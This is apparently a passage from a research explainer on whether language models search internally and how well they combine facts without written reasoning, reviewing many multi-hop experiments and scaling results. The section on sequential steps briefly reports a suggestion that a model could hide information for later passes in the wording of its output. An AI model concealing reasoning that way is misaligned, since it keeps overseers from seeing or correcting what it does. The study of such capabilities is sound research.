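*L* measures how bad an answer *y* is for problem *x*, and *D* measures how far the network's output is from a known good solution. The direct method minimizes *L* again for every problem, while the amortised method minimizes *D* once, during training, and afterwards only evaluates the function *f*.

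Another reader gave an example with language models. Suppose a developer has a *reward model*, a second network that rates answers. The developer can generate many answers to a question and keep the one with the highest rating, which is direct optimization. Or the developer can use the ratings to train the language model to produce a highly rated answer on the first attempt. This is amortized optimization, and it doesn't require comparing answers when the user asks a question.

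By this definition, nearly all of modern machine learning is amortised, including language models. The 2019 question is then whether a network that has learned such a function also contains a direct optimizer. Millidge thought it might, because for some problems the best way to get the right answer is to solve them on the spot.

For most text, though, direct search is probably a poor use of computation. Search works poorly when each step offers many options, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible continuations just ten tokens long. It also works poorly when the outcome is partly random or important facts are hidden, and both are true of predicting what a stranger will write. One commenter on the post added that small errors in predicting consequences grow quickly over a long plan, until the plan is of little use. A learned function avoids these difficulties because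 it never works through the consequences.

A heuristic can also replace much of a search. NicholasKees and janus, who also count optimization in bits, point out that many of the bits can come from representing the problem well. Chess masters remember positions by grouping the pieces into familiar structures, and their advantage over novices disappears when the pieces are placed randomly. These structures leave out most arrangements that would never come up in a game.

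Suppose a text has 1,024 possible continuations, so choosing one takes ten bits of information. If a small model's learned features rule out all but 64, a search has to supply the remaining six bits. If a larger model's features rule out all but two, a search has to supply only one bit. More parameters give the model room for more of these features, and more data helps it learn when each one applies. But a search still needs layers to generate and evaluate candidates, and training could use those layers to improve the heuristics instead. On this reasoning, as models grow, the benefit of searching could shrink faster than the benefit of using those layers for heuristics, and search might never become the better use of them.

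That argument goes further than anything its sources claim. Millidge writes that extra computation goes into a better approximation of the distribution of solutions in the training data, but does not say that search is never worthwhile. Millidge predicts that human-level AI in general will be a mostly amortised hybrid, but calls this prediction highly uncertain. Millidge compares such a hybrid to people, who mostly act on habit but can plan when a problem is new and important. NicholasKees and janus mention a "giant bag of heuristics" only as something transformers might turn out to be, and they also give the compression argument for search.

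The heuristics view is weakest on unfamiliar problems. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computation, whereas one that relies on a learned function must first be trained on millions of games. Learned functions are also unlikely to work arbitrarily far outside their training data, and Millidge expected them to improve with scale at a sharply diminishing rate. If the next small reduction in error requires several times as much data and computation, even a clumsy search routine might achieve it with less.

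Readers of the post also disagreed about whether the behaviour of language models implies internal search. One argued that the models imitate goal-directed people so well that they must be doing something close to search. Another replied that enormous amounts of training could produce heuristics that look goal-directed but involve no search.

### Sequential steps matter more than parameters

The view that sequential steps are the main constraint is stated most clearly in a postscript to Millidge's post, which argues that direct optimizers typically need a lot of iteration and branching. A network with a fixed-length forward pass and no recurrence allows little of either, so a powerful optimizer would be hard to build inside it. NicholasKees and janus note that some algorithms are simple to describe but need more serial steps than a transformer has. Even Steinhardt, whose essay mostly supports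 the search view, says in a footnote that a transformer with *L* layers cannot simulate circuits whose depth grows faster than linearly in *L*.

More parameters don't necessarily help with this. Suppose a puzzle takes 200 moves to solve, and the network has to work out the effect of each move before considering the next. Making every layer ten times wider adds many parameters but no extra rounds of computation. The wider network could store more information about puzzles of this type and might find a shortcut. If there is no shortcut, it will run out of layers before it reaches the solution.

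Generating text lets a model continue a computation over several forward passes. Millidge distinguishes optimizers within a forward pass from optimizers that form across several passes, and regards chain-of-thought prompting as a way to elicit "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability". An optimizer that forms across several passes wouldn't have to be visible. Millidge suggests that a model could hide information for later passes in the wording of its output, though this would probably be hard to learn from ordinary text prediction. It would be much easier if the model wrote notes for itself in a scratchpad or an external memory.

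A recurrent network, such as the Sokoban network, gets extra rounds of computation by running the same layers again. Taufeeque and colleagues begin their 2024 paper on that network by observing that people choose better chess moves when they have more time, and that language models do better when they reason step by step. The sequential-steps view attributes both improvements to the additional steps, and it implies that enlarging a network that answers immediately would help comparatively little.

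The strong form of this view faces good objections. Demski thought a lack of recurrence should matter little if a model does the same things without it. GPT-3 keeps no separate memory from one token to the next, but it can reconstruct what it needs from the text so far. A reader of Millidge's post doubted that anyone knows what architecture a direct optimizer requires, since networks without recurrence can compute a very wide range of things. A network can also evaluate many candidates in parallel, so comparing four possible rhymes may take no more layers than comparing two.

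For these reasons, the sequential-steps view is more convincing about long searches than short ones. Millidge wrote that building an optimizer inside the network might become easier as developers scale networks up or improve their architecture. Larger models often have more layers, so this view is compatible with bigger models searching more, though it offers a different explanation.

### What would settle the disagreement

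Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". If it covers any process that reduces a large set of possibilities to one good answer, then a rich enough set of heuristics qualifies, and the first two views can hardly conflict. They do conflict if search means comparing candidates, but it isn't obvious what the candidates would be in a language model. The discussion of *Searching for Searching for Search* suggests that the relevant output is a distribution over possible next tokens rather than the token the software picks. The network can compute that single distribution without searching.

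Steinhardt's second principle is that complex heuristics replace simple ones. A supporter of the heuristics view could accept this unchanged, so the views are easy to confuse. The dispute is over whether the complex heuristics eventually include one that compares candidates, and settling that requires evidence from inside the network.

All three views allow larger models to make fewer mistakes, but they differ about which mistakes should go away. If models are learning general procedures, failures should become rarer even on combinations of facts or moves unlike anything in the training data. Models that are learning better heuristics should improve mainly on familiar types of problem. One reader of Millidge's post expected errors on unfamiliar data to fall with scale, but doubted that anyone could predict the fall precisely, because nobody can list all the ways data might be unfamiliar.

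Separating the effects of size and depth requires a different comparison. Researchers could compare two models with the same number of parameters and the same training data but different numbers of layers, or run one model's layers more times. If the extra steps help and extra parameters at the same depth do not, that would support the sequential-steps view. A larger model of the same depth that manages longer chains of reasoning would be evidence against it, unless the model has learned to do the work in parallel.

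None of these writers made a full set of predictions, so the table lists what each view implies in its pure form. Unless an entry says otherwise, it applies to models that answer without writing out any reasoning. The search view's first two entries involve combining facts, which is not itself a search, so they rest on the broader idea that larger models learn general procedures.

| As models grow | Scale brings search | Scale brings better heuristics | Sequential steps matter more |
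|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts | Models combine facts more reliably, including facts that never appeared together in training | Models improve most on combinations similar to ones in the training data | Once a model knows the facts, more layers help it chain them and more parameters alone do not |
| Failures to combine facts | Failures become rarer on familiar and unfamiliar questions alike | Failures persist on rare and unfamiliar combinations | Failures persist on long chains, but go away when the model writes out the steps or repeats its layers |
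| Planning words ahead | Models represent several possible later words, rate them and choose one | Models represent later words more often, but retrieve them by association | Models of any size can look a short way ahead, and longer plans need written reasoning or more depth |
| Tasks that require search | Models solve new types of puzzle, and researchers find candidates and evaluations in the activations | Models do well on familiar puzzles and much worse when a change makes the learned patterns useless | Success drops beyond a difficulty set by depth, while models that write or repeat their layers get further |

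## Do larger models combine more facts in one pass?

Suppose someone asks a language model which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Answering takes two lookups, or *hops*, the first to find that Tesla died at 86 and the second to find that element 86 is radon. The number 86 is the *bridge entity*, the unstated item that links the two hops. A model that writes out its reasoning can write "86" and then look up the element, but a model that has to answer immediately must find the number and use it inside the network.

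This is harder than two separate lookups because the layers run in a fixed order. The network has to retrieve Tesla's age early enough to leave layers for retrieving the element. If it retrieves 86 only near the last layer, the earlier layers that could have turned it into "radon" have already run. A larger model might do better because it has more layers, or because it retrieves each fact sooner.

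### Inside a two-hop answer

Lindsey and colleagues gave the most detailed picture of such a chain when they traced the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where swapping Texas for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. They built an approximate copy of the network that replaces the neurons of the feed-forward layers with 30 million features, which are units that are easier to interpret. They then grouped features with related meanings and traced which groups activate which others.

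"Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together, the "Texas" features and the capital-naming features promote "Austin".

Because the copy is imperfect, the team tested the diagram's routes in the original model and got results that fit the diagram. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote naming a capital made the model write something other than a capital.

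The California features came from a matching prompt about Oakland. The team also swapped in features for places that are not US states, and some of these needed a stronger injection before the answer changed. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such places fit less naturally into the circuit. If so, the second hop is partly specialized for states rather than a general rule for finding any place's capital.

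Newer Claude models may have a more general mechanism. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 keep a small, changing set of concepts in a format that many parts of the network can read. These concepts often appear in neither the prompt nor the output. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex internal reasoning. With a shared format, the model could look up element 86 in the Tesla question regardless of where the number came from.

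### The compositionality gap

Most research on combining facts has scored models' answers to many questions. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the *compositionality gap*. Among questions whose two component questions a model answers correctly, the gap is the share that the model still gets wrong. If there are 100 such questions and the model answers 60 correctly, its gap is 40%.

The gap between models' performance on single facts and on combinations of them did not shrink as models grew. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), this was because larger models improved faster on single facts.

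The test had a flaw because models could answer some of its questions without combining facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, searched one public training corpus and found that for 85% of the questions, the subject and answer appeared together in at least one document. For questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, the figure was 100%. A model could associate the celebrity directly with the city, without retrieving the country. But larger models store more such associations, which should have narrowed their gap. The gap stayed about the same, so if anything, the flaw makes the early result look worse for larger models.

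### Which hop improved with size?

In February 2024, Yang and colleagues looked for each of the two hops separately inside three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

For the first hop, they measured *entity recall*. They took the activations at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", treated them as last-layer activations, and read off the log-probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". Then they changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist", so that the phrase no longer referred to Wonder. If the model identifies who the phrase refers to, recall should be higher with the original wording. By chance, it would be higher half the time.

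The second hop requires the model to use Wonder once it has recalled him. For this, the team compared the model's predictions after the two-hop prompt, *p*₂, with its predictions after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", *p*₁:

```
consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)
H(q, p)     = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ
```

*H* is the cross-entropy, which is high when one distribution gives little probability to tokens that the other considers likely. Consistency is therefore higher when the two prompts lead to similar predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct. The researchers then nudged the activations *x* in the direction that increases recall fastest, and checked whether consistency rose too:

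```
x(α) = x + α ∇recall(x)
the second hop counts as present if d(consistency)/dα > 0 at α = 0
```

The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test, at whichever layer had the highest share.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, changing the song | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| First hop, changing the relation | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

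Larger models were better at the first hop, working out who sang "Superstition", but no better at the second, using the result. When the researchers changed the song or other starting entity, the number of question types with a first-hop rate above 80% rose from 18 of 52 in the smallest model to 34 in the largest. For the second hop, the number fell from 10 to 5. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the compositionality gap did not shrink.

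However, the tests examine only one possible route through one layer at a time, and a model might combine facts by another route. They also record only whether consistency rises, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. Yang and colleagues say their figures may be a lower bound.

### Removing the shortcuts

In November 2024, Yang and colleagues returned to counting correct answers, but with much more strictly selected questions. They kept a question only if its subject and answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They gave the remaining 7,232 questions to 41 models with up to 123 billion disclosed parameters. In scoring each model, they excluded questions it answered correctly with the subject removed, since it might have been guessing, and questions where it wrote the bridge entity before the answer.

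Their measure, *latent composability*, is the share of combined questions a model gets right when it knows both facts, roughly the reverse of the compositionality gap. The best scores were 8.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it wrote out its reasoning.

The low scores mostly reflect questions whose bridge is a year, such as "The winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in this person's birth year was". There are 6,975 of these questions. Only 166 use a country as the bridge, because most people and universities appear in some document alongside facts about their country, and the filter removed those questions.

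| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

So the best models of 2024 could already combine two facts reliably in one narrow area. Leftover shortcuts don't seem to explain the country results, because composability fell by only about 3% in relative terms when the team also excluded pairs that appeared together in Google Search results. The team speculates that training text combines facts about countries more often, which gives models more practice at it. This would fit the heuristics view, since the skill would be strongest where models had practiced it in training.

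Larger models did slightly better in every family without written reasoning. On questions where both models knew the component facts, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Accuracy rose much more with size when models wrote out their reasoning. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step without writing out the steps did not help, and the model scored 6.1%.

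The study's clearest evidence of real composition comes from a small model, OLMo 7B. Its training data is public, so the researchers could confirm that a question's subject and answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. At some stage of training, OLMo learned both facts needed to answer 110 of these questions. It answered 13 of the 110 correctly at some point, and 12 of those only after it had learned both facts. Even a 7-billion-parameter model can therefore compose facts without a memorized shortcut, though it rarely does.

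### Unrelated facts in 2026

By January 2026, some models had become much better at combining facts that have little to do with each other. In a test published that month, each question starts with a fact whose value is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. That number is then used to identify another element, the state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number. Questions with more hops might also ask for the state's flower or the winner's day of birth.

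The test uses real facts, partly because models combine invented facts much less successfully. Teaching a model invented facts by further training, as in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), rules out memorized answers. With real facts, the test has to make lucky answers unlikely, so always giving the most common answer to a type of question scores below 5%. The same limit applies to the intermediate steps. The test also avoids phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson rather than as something to look up.

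| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

GPT-4 scored no better on three hops than guessing might produce. On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4, so scores did not rise steadily from one release to the next, even within one company.

Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Its failures without written reasoning therefore come almost entirely from failing to combine facts. The test included these checks only for Opus 4.5, so older models may have failed some questions because they lacked a fact.

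Differences in knowledge may also explain part of Gemini's lead. On a subset of two-hop questions with better-known facts, Opus 4 rose to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro fell to 53%. The author tentatively attributes this to Gemini being much better at recalling obscure award winners. A model that recalls facts more easily may have more layers left for the next hop, but it may also just know more of the answers.

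The failure at four hops looks more like a limit than an accumulation of errors. Gemini's score fell from 60% on two hops to 34% on three. The same proportional drop would have left it at about 19% on four hops, well above chance. This comparison is rough because the mix of questions changes with the number of hops.

The limit also seems to involve recalling facts rather than following a chain of them. In another experiment, the prompt included tables of all the facts needed, such as who won a prize each year. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and scored above 75% on four-hop questions. Matching table entries is apparently easier to repeat within one pass than retrieving facts from the model's parameters.

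Models also did better at adding the answers to several separate questions, which can be looked up in parallel, than at following a chain with the same number of hops. On sums of six answers, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, even though the totals were typically in the hundreds.

### Filler tokens and the Gemini caveat

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro in the table depend on *filler tokens*. After each question, the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 300 before the model had to answer. The numbers were the same for every question, so they contained no reasoning. But the model performs computation at every token, so the filler gave it more computation to use when it answered.

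| Model and number of hops | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, two hops | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, three hops | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4, two hops | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4, three hops | 5% | 7% |

Repeating the question several times helped about as much. Both methods still count as a single pass, because none of the model's own output goes back into the first layer. Filler adds no layers, so the improvement must come from extra computation alongside the original steps. For example, the network could retrieve the same fact at many positions and use whichever result was ready in time, although it is not possible to tell from the scores whether it does.

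The Gemini results are also less certain because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off. The author wrote the start of the model's answer, accessed the model through OpenRouter, a service that provides many companies' models, and marked a response wrong if it included any reasoning. Gemini might still have produced reasoning that OpenRouter didn't return. The author estimated a bit less than a 10% chance that this seriously inflated the scores. Hidden written reasoning should have made four-hop questions easy too, but Gemini failed those.

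### How Leo Gao's forecast fared

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts unless they wrote out their reasoning. Gao turned the prediction into questions on Manifold, a forecasting site where users bet on outcomes. One was whether a model could, by 2026, add the atomic number of uranium to the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death (92 plus 76, or 168). A harder one involved naming the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 plus 6 is 82, the atomic number of lead).

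Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered the easier question correctly in all 128 attempts. On the harder one, Gemini succeeded 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time. On wider sets of similar questions, Gemini scored 89% and Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% when the answer was the sum itself. Their scores fell to 36% and 7.3% when they had to take one more step and convert the sum into an element.

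The write-up of the January test concluded that Gao had been wrong and that both questions should resolve to yes. This seems fair for the easier question. The evidence on the harder one depends on Gemini's results. The original question probably didn't allow prompts with worked examples, but Gemini also succeeded with simpler prompts. Subramani, who tested later models, did not recall any compelling evidence that a model before GPT-6 Astra could do the task in Gao's market. Subramani also noted that it might be hard to stop Claude models from reasoning at all.

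### Models released later in 2026

The improvement sped up with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Subramani wrote 24 new prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, telling both to answer immediately. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens on any run. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. Subramani estimated that Sol could handle two or three hops, and Astra four or five, even when some of the facts were fairly obscure.

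One group of prompts adds steps to the same chain. Each prompt asks for the airport that serves a certain capital, the number of letters in the surname of the inventor the airport is named after, and the element with that atomic number. The prompts differ in how they identify the capital.

| How the prompt identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name: Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
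| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra can handle longer chains than Sol, but its accuracy still falls with each added step, so it also has a limit. Subramani wrote the questions specially for this test, so Astra probably hadn't memorized the answers, though it may have skipped some steps. The question set is small and informal, and its scores can't be compared directly with those from January.

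Broader tests also found a jump. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without written reasoning. For each model, it estimated how long people need for a task that the model gets right half the time. This time doubled roughly every year and reached about three minutes with GPT-5.5. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applies the same tests to Astra and gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is uncertain because Astra came close to the maximum score on the tests overall. Astra did much better than earlier models on chains of lookups.

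Astra may not be a standard transformer, however. It reportedly uses *recurrent depth*, which means running some layers more than once, according to a report by The Information that TechCrunch cited and Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quoted. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, treats the architecture as rumour. If the report is right, Astra's advantage may have little to do with its parameter count.

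### How much of the improvement comes from size

Scores improved between the releases of GPT-4 and Astra, but the models' sizes aren't known, and their training also changed from release to release. Opus 4.5's lower score shows that later models aren't always better at this, but without parameter counts, that score isn't evidence for or against an effect of size.

The comparisons within model families are older and showed smaller effects. In LLaMA-2, a tenfold increase in parameters improved the first hop but left the second about the same. In the shortcut-free test of November 2024, larger models composed facts slightly better even when the smaller ones knew the same facts.

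*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tests mathematics rather than stored facts. It measures how often reasoning models reach the right answer internally before they write it. The 32-billion-parameter model did this more often than the 7-billion-parameter model in every language tested. But the ability was weak in languages with little training data, even in the larger model, and it dropped sharply in both models on competition problems, which need longer reasoning.

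Larger models therefore seem to combine somewhat more facts in one pass, but these differences are much smaller than the difference between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Either the effect of size grows once models are large enough, or much of the progress since 2023 comes from something else. The published comparisons do not separate these two explanations, because nobody outside the companies knows the sizes of the models that improved most.

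### From combining facts to searching

Neither the Tesla question nor the Dallas one requires comparing candidates, so higher accuracy on such chains supports only the claim that models compose facts. Even success on ten-hop chains would not be evidence of search.

Reversing the question would make it more informative. To answer "Which inventor died at an age equal to the atomic number of radon?", the model has to get from 86 to a person. Text seldom lists inventors by their age at death, so the model may have no stored link from 86 to Tesla. It could instead retrieve several inventors and their ages at death (75 for Alexander Graham Bell, 84 for Thomas Edison, 86 for Tesla) and choose the one that matches, which would be a short internal search. This might not need much more depth than the original question, because the network could retrieve all the ages in parallel.

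A correct answer alone would not show this, since the model might have a link from 86 to Tesla after all. Researchers would need to find Bell and Edison in the activations as well as Tesla, along with some signal of how well each fits. They could then strengthen Edison's signal without changing the number 86 or the stored ages. If the model chooses by comparing these signals, its answer should change to Edison.

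Two of Subramani's prompts come closer to requiring a comparison. One asks for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra was right every time and Sol never was. A network could answer by going through physicists and checking how their names are spelled. Alternatively, the letters and the word "physicist" could each promote suitable names until one stood out, much as Texas and the push to name a capital together promote "Austin". The other prompt asks for the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, which a network could find by comparing four cities or by recalling a single fact about Belgrade. Subramani recorded only the answers, which fit either explanation.

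## Where combining facts still fails

By late 2026, the best models could answer some questions that required combining four or five real facts without writing out any intermediate steps. But a model can fail completely at the much easier task of combining two new facts that researchers taught it separately. Several experiments have traced such failures to how transformers store facts, and some also tested whether larger networks do better.

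### Two invented facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans made up 693 pairs of facts about fictional couples. One pair is that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question is where Russ's spouse was born. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on the facts, meaning they trained the finished models further.

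For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the combined question, answered both with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts, each in 30 different wordings, and were then tested on the combined questions. Because the people are fictional and the two facts never appear in the same document, a model can't have memorized the answer.

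All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They did well on the combined questions when they wrote out the intermediate step, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The team also checked the two open models, Llama and Qwen, for partial progress. Throughout training, these models assigned the correct city about the same probability as a city picked at random from the answers to other questions.

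GPT-4o failed just as the 8-billion-parameter Llama did. This is a poor test of whether size helps, because GPT-4o also did worse than GPT-4o mini when reasoning in writing, and the authors suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service teaches GPT-4o new facts less effectively.

Llama 3 8B did better when the team changed how it got the facts:

| Where the two facts come from | Accuracy without written reasoning |
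|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, in separate documents | Chance |
| Fine-tuning, in the same document | Above chance |
| The prompt, among ten unrelated pairs | Above chance |
| Fine-tuning for the first fact, original training for the second | About 20% |

In the last row, the team taught the model invented facts, such as that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that also required a real fact, such as who created that person's favourite language. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it could have answered roughly 65% of the questions by combining facts. It answered about a third of those correctly.

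This result changed how the researchers interpreted their work. They had expected a general failure like the *reversal curse*, in which a model that learns "A is B" can't get from B back to A, and a 2024 version of the paper called it the "two-hop curse". The later version, which adds the mixed questions, describes language models as "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning". It also warns that a model may fail because the test is artificial or succeed because it memorized the answer, and it doesn't settle how the ability changes with model size.

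### Running out of useful layers

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in models' failures on real facts. One of their prompts is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To find which layers represent Lennon, they copied activations for the word "Imagine" from different layers into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe what the activation represents. If the model wrote about John Lennon, they counted the bridge entity as present at that layer.

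Bridge entities such as Lennon usually appeared in the early layers, and the final answer appeared later, at the end of the prompt. The team suspected that failures happen when the bridge entity appears too late, in layers that no longer hold the fact needed for the second lookup.

The researchers tested this with *back-patching*. They recorded an activation at one layer, then ran the same prompt again and inserted the recording at an earlier layer. This gave the network more layers in which to use its partial result. The table covers questions the model got wrong despite knowing the component facts. The last column gives the share of these failures that back-patching at the end of the prompt could correct.

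| Model | Layers | Bridge appears (correct answers) | Bridge appears (failures) | Failures corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | Layer 8.9 | Layer 9.1 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 62% |

The back-patching results are better evidence than the layer numbers. In two of the six models, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures than in correct answers, and in LLaMA 2 7B the difference is tiny. Biran and colleagues used a lenient test for correction, though, counting a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer network has 496 such pairs and an 80-layer network has 3,160, so the 70B model's higher correction rate may be partly due to more attempts.

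In the 70B model's failures, the bridge entity appeared with about 50 layers left, compared with about 20 in LLaMA 3 8B. If running the earlier layers again fixes more than half of those failures, the problem is probably that the later layers lack the necessary information rather than that there are too few of them.

To store the facts in the order the questions needed them, Balesni and colleagues trained the invented couples' marriages into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the birthplaces into the layers above. They then trained the whole network on the full questions, but accuracy stayed at chance. They also rewarded the network for representing the spouse partway through the forward pass. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions more generally whether models handle successive hops in successive groups of layers.

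### Storing each fact twice

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for what the later layers lack. They trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. Every fact appeared on its own in the training data. The data also included many two-hop combinations of facts, but 5% of the facts never appeared in any combination.

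The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when it could answer at most 9.2% of new combinations of facts from the 95%. The team kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on these combinations rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*. On combinations of facts from the remaining 5%, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

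The team used causal interventions to find out why. The lower layers look up the first fact and produce the bridge entity, and the upper layers look up the second fact. Because the upper layers can't send the bridge entity back down, they need their own copy of any fact they use. Training creates that copy only for facts that some training question uses as the second fact. Suppose a network has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. If no training question used her birth year as the second fact, it is stored only in the lower layers, and the network can't work out when Barack's wife was born.

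Storing two copies of the single facts still takes less room than memorizing every combination. In one version of the experiment, the training data contained 273,600 combinations. A network that memorizes them along with the single facts has to store 313,600 items, while one that composes them needs to store at most 80,000. The switch to composition also came sooner when the team strengthened weight decay, a penalty that pushes parameters towards zero and so discourages wasteful solutions.

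Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used the same kind of data to test each hop separately. After long enough training, a fact that had never appeared in a combination could serve as the first hop but not as the second. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, likewise found that success on the second hop depends on which combinations the network saw in training.

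In Zhang and colleagues' slightly different account, when a network learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only have to convert it into output. So the upper layers aren't trained to look anything up. To test this, the team trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as internal representations instead of words. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions the network had been failing. This result fits the duplicated-storage explanation equally well, since the extra training may have given the upper layers the copies of the facts they lacked.

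Either account fits the results for Russ and Hay. Hay's birthplace had never been used as a second hop, while who created Scala is a real fact that ordinary text may well combine with others. Balesni and colleagues propose instead that a model represents the bridge entity in one form as an answer and in another as the start of a lookup, but they acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the mixed questions work. They did not test questions with a real fact followed by an invented one, which should be harder if the second hop is what limits the model.

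### Measuring the second copy

If a network stores each fact twice, combining facts should take twice as much of its memory. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) tested this by measuring how much networks of different sizes could learn, assuming a capacity of about two bits per parameter.

In an example with 1,000 people, each person has 17 relations to others, such as a boss or a best friend. Identifying one of the 1,000 takes about ten bits. The table shows roughly how many bits must be stored to answer every two-hop question about them, not counting the storage of names.

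| Method | Items to store | Bits | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorize every two-hop answer | 289,000 | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |
| Keep a separate copy of the facts for each hop | 34,000 | 340,000 | 170,000 |
| Keep one copy and use it twice | 17,000 | 170,000 | 85,000 |

The networks' capacity fitted storing two copies of the facts better than either alternative. When the networks wrote out the intermediate answer, their capacity fitted one copy, as expected if a network can reuse the same stored facts in the next pass. Johnston and colleagues don't regard this as conclusive. Their networks stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, and the largest had 15 million parameters.

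Without written reasoning, the networks also failed whenever training had never used a fact as the first hop, even if the fact appeared elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found that the first hop eventually works, as did Balesni and colleagues in the mixed questions. It is unclear why these findings differ. In all of these results, knowing a fact was not enough for a network to use it as the second hop.

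Johnston and colleagues also trained probes to find the bridge entity. The probes did no better on networks that composed facts than on networks that had memorized the answers, although the two kinds of network behaved differently on new questions. So a failed probe would have been poor evidence that a network wasn't composing facts.

A larger network has room for more second copies, but size alone doesn't cause training to create them. When Wang, Yue and colleagues repeated their experiment with larger networks, the networks learned in fewer steps but still failed on the same combinations.

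### Comparisons avoid the problem

The same researchers trained transformers to say which of two people is older. The transformers succeeded even with people whose ages were never compared in training. Their lower layers look up both ages at the same time and their upper layers compare them, so the network needs to store each age only once.

Internal search needs comparisons of this kind. A network that can't get from Russ to Showing might still be able to compare two candidates if it can retrieve a value for each in parallel. In this experiment, though, the question names both people, while a network that searches would have to generate the candidates itself.

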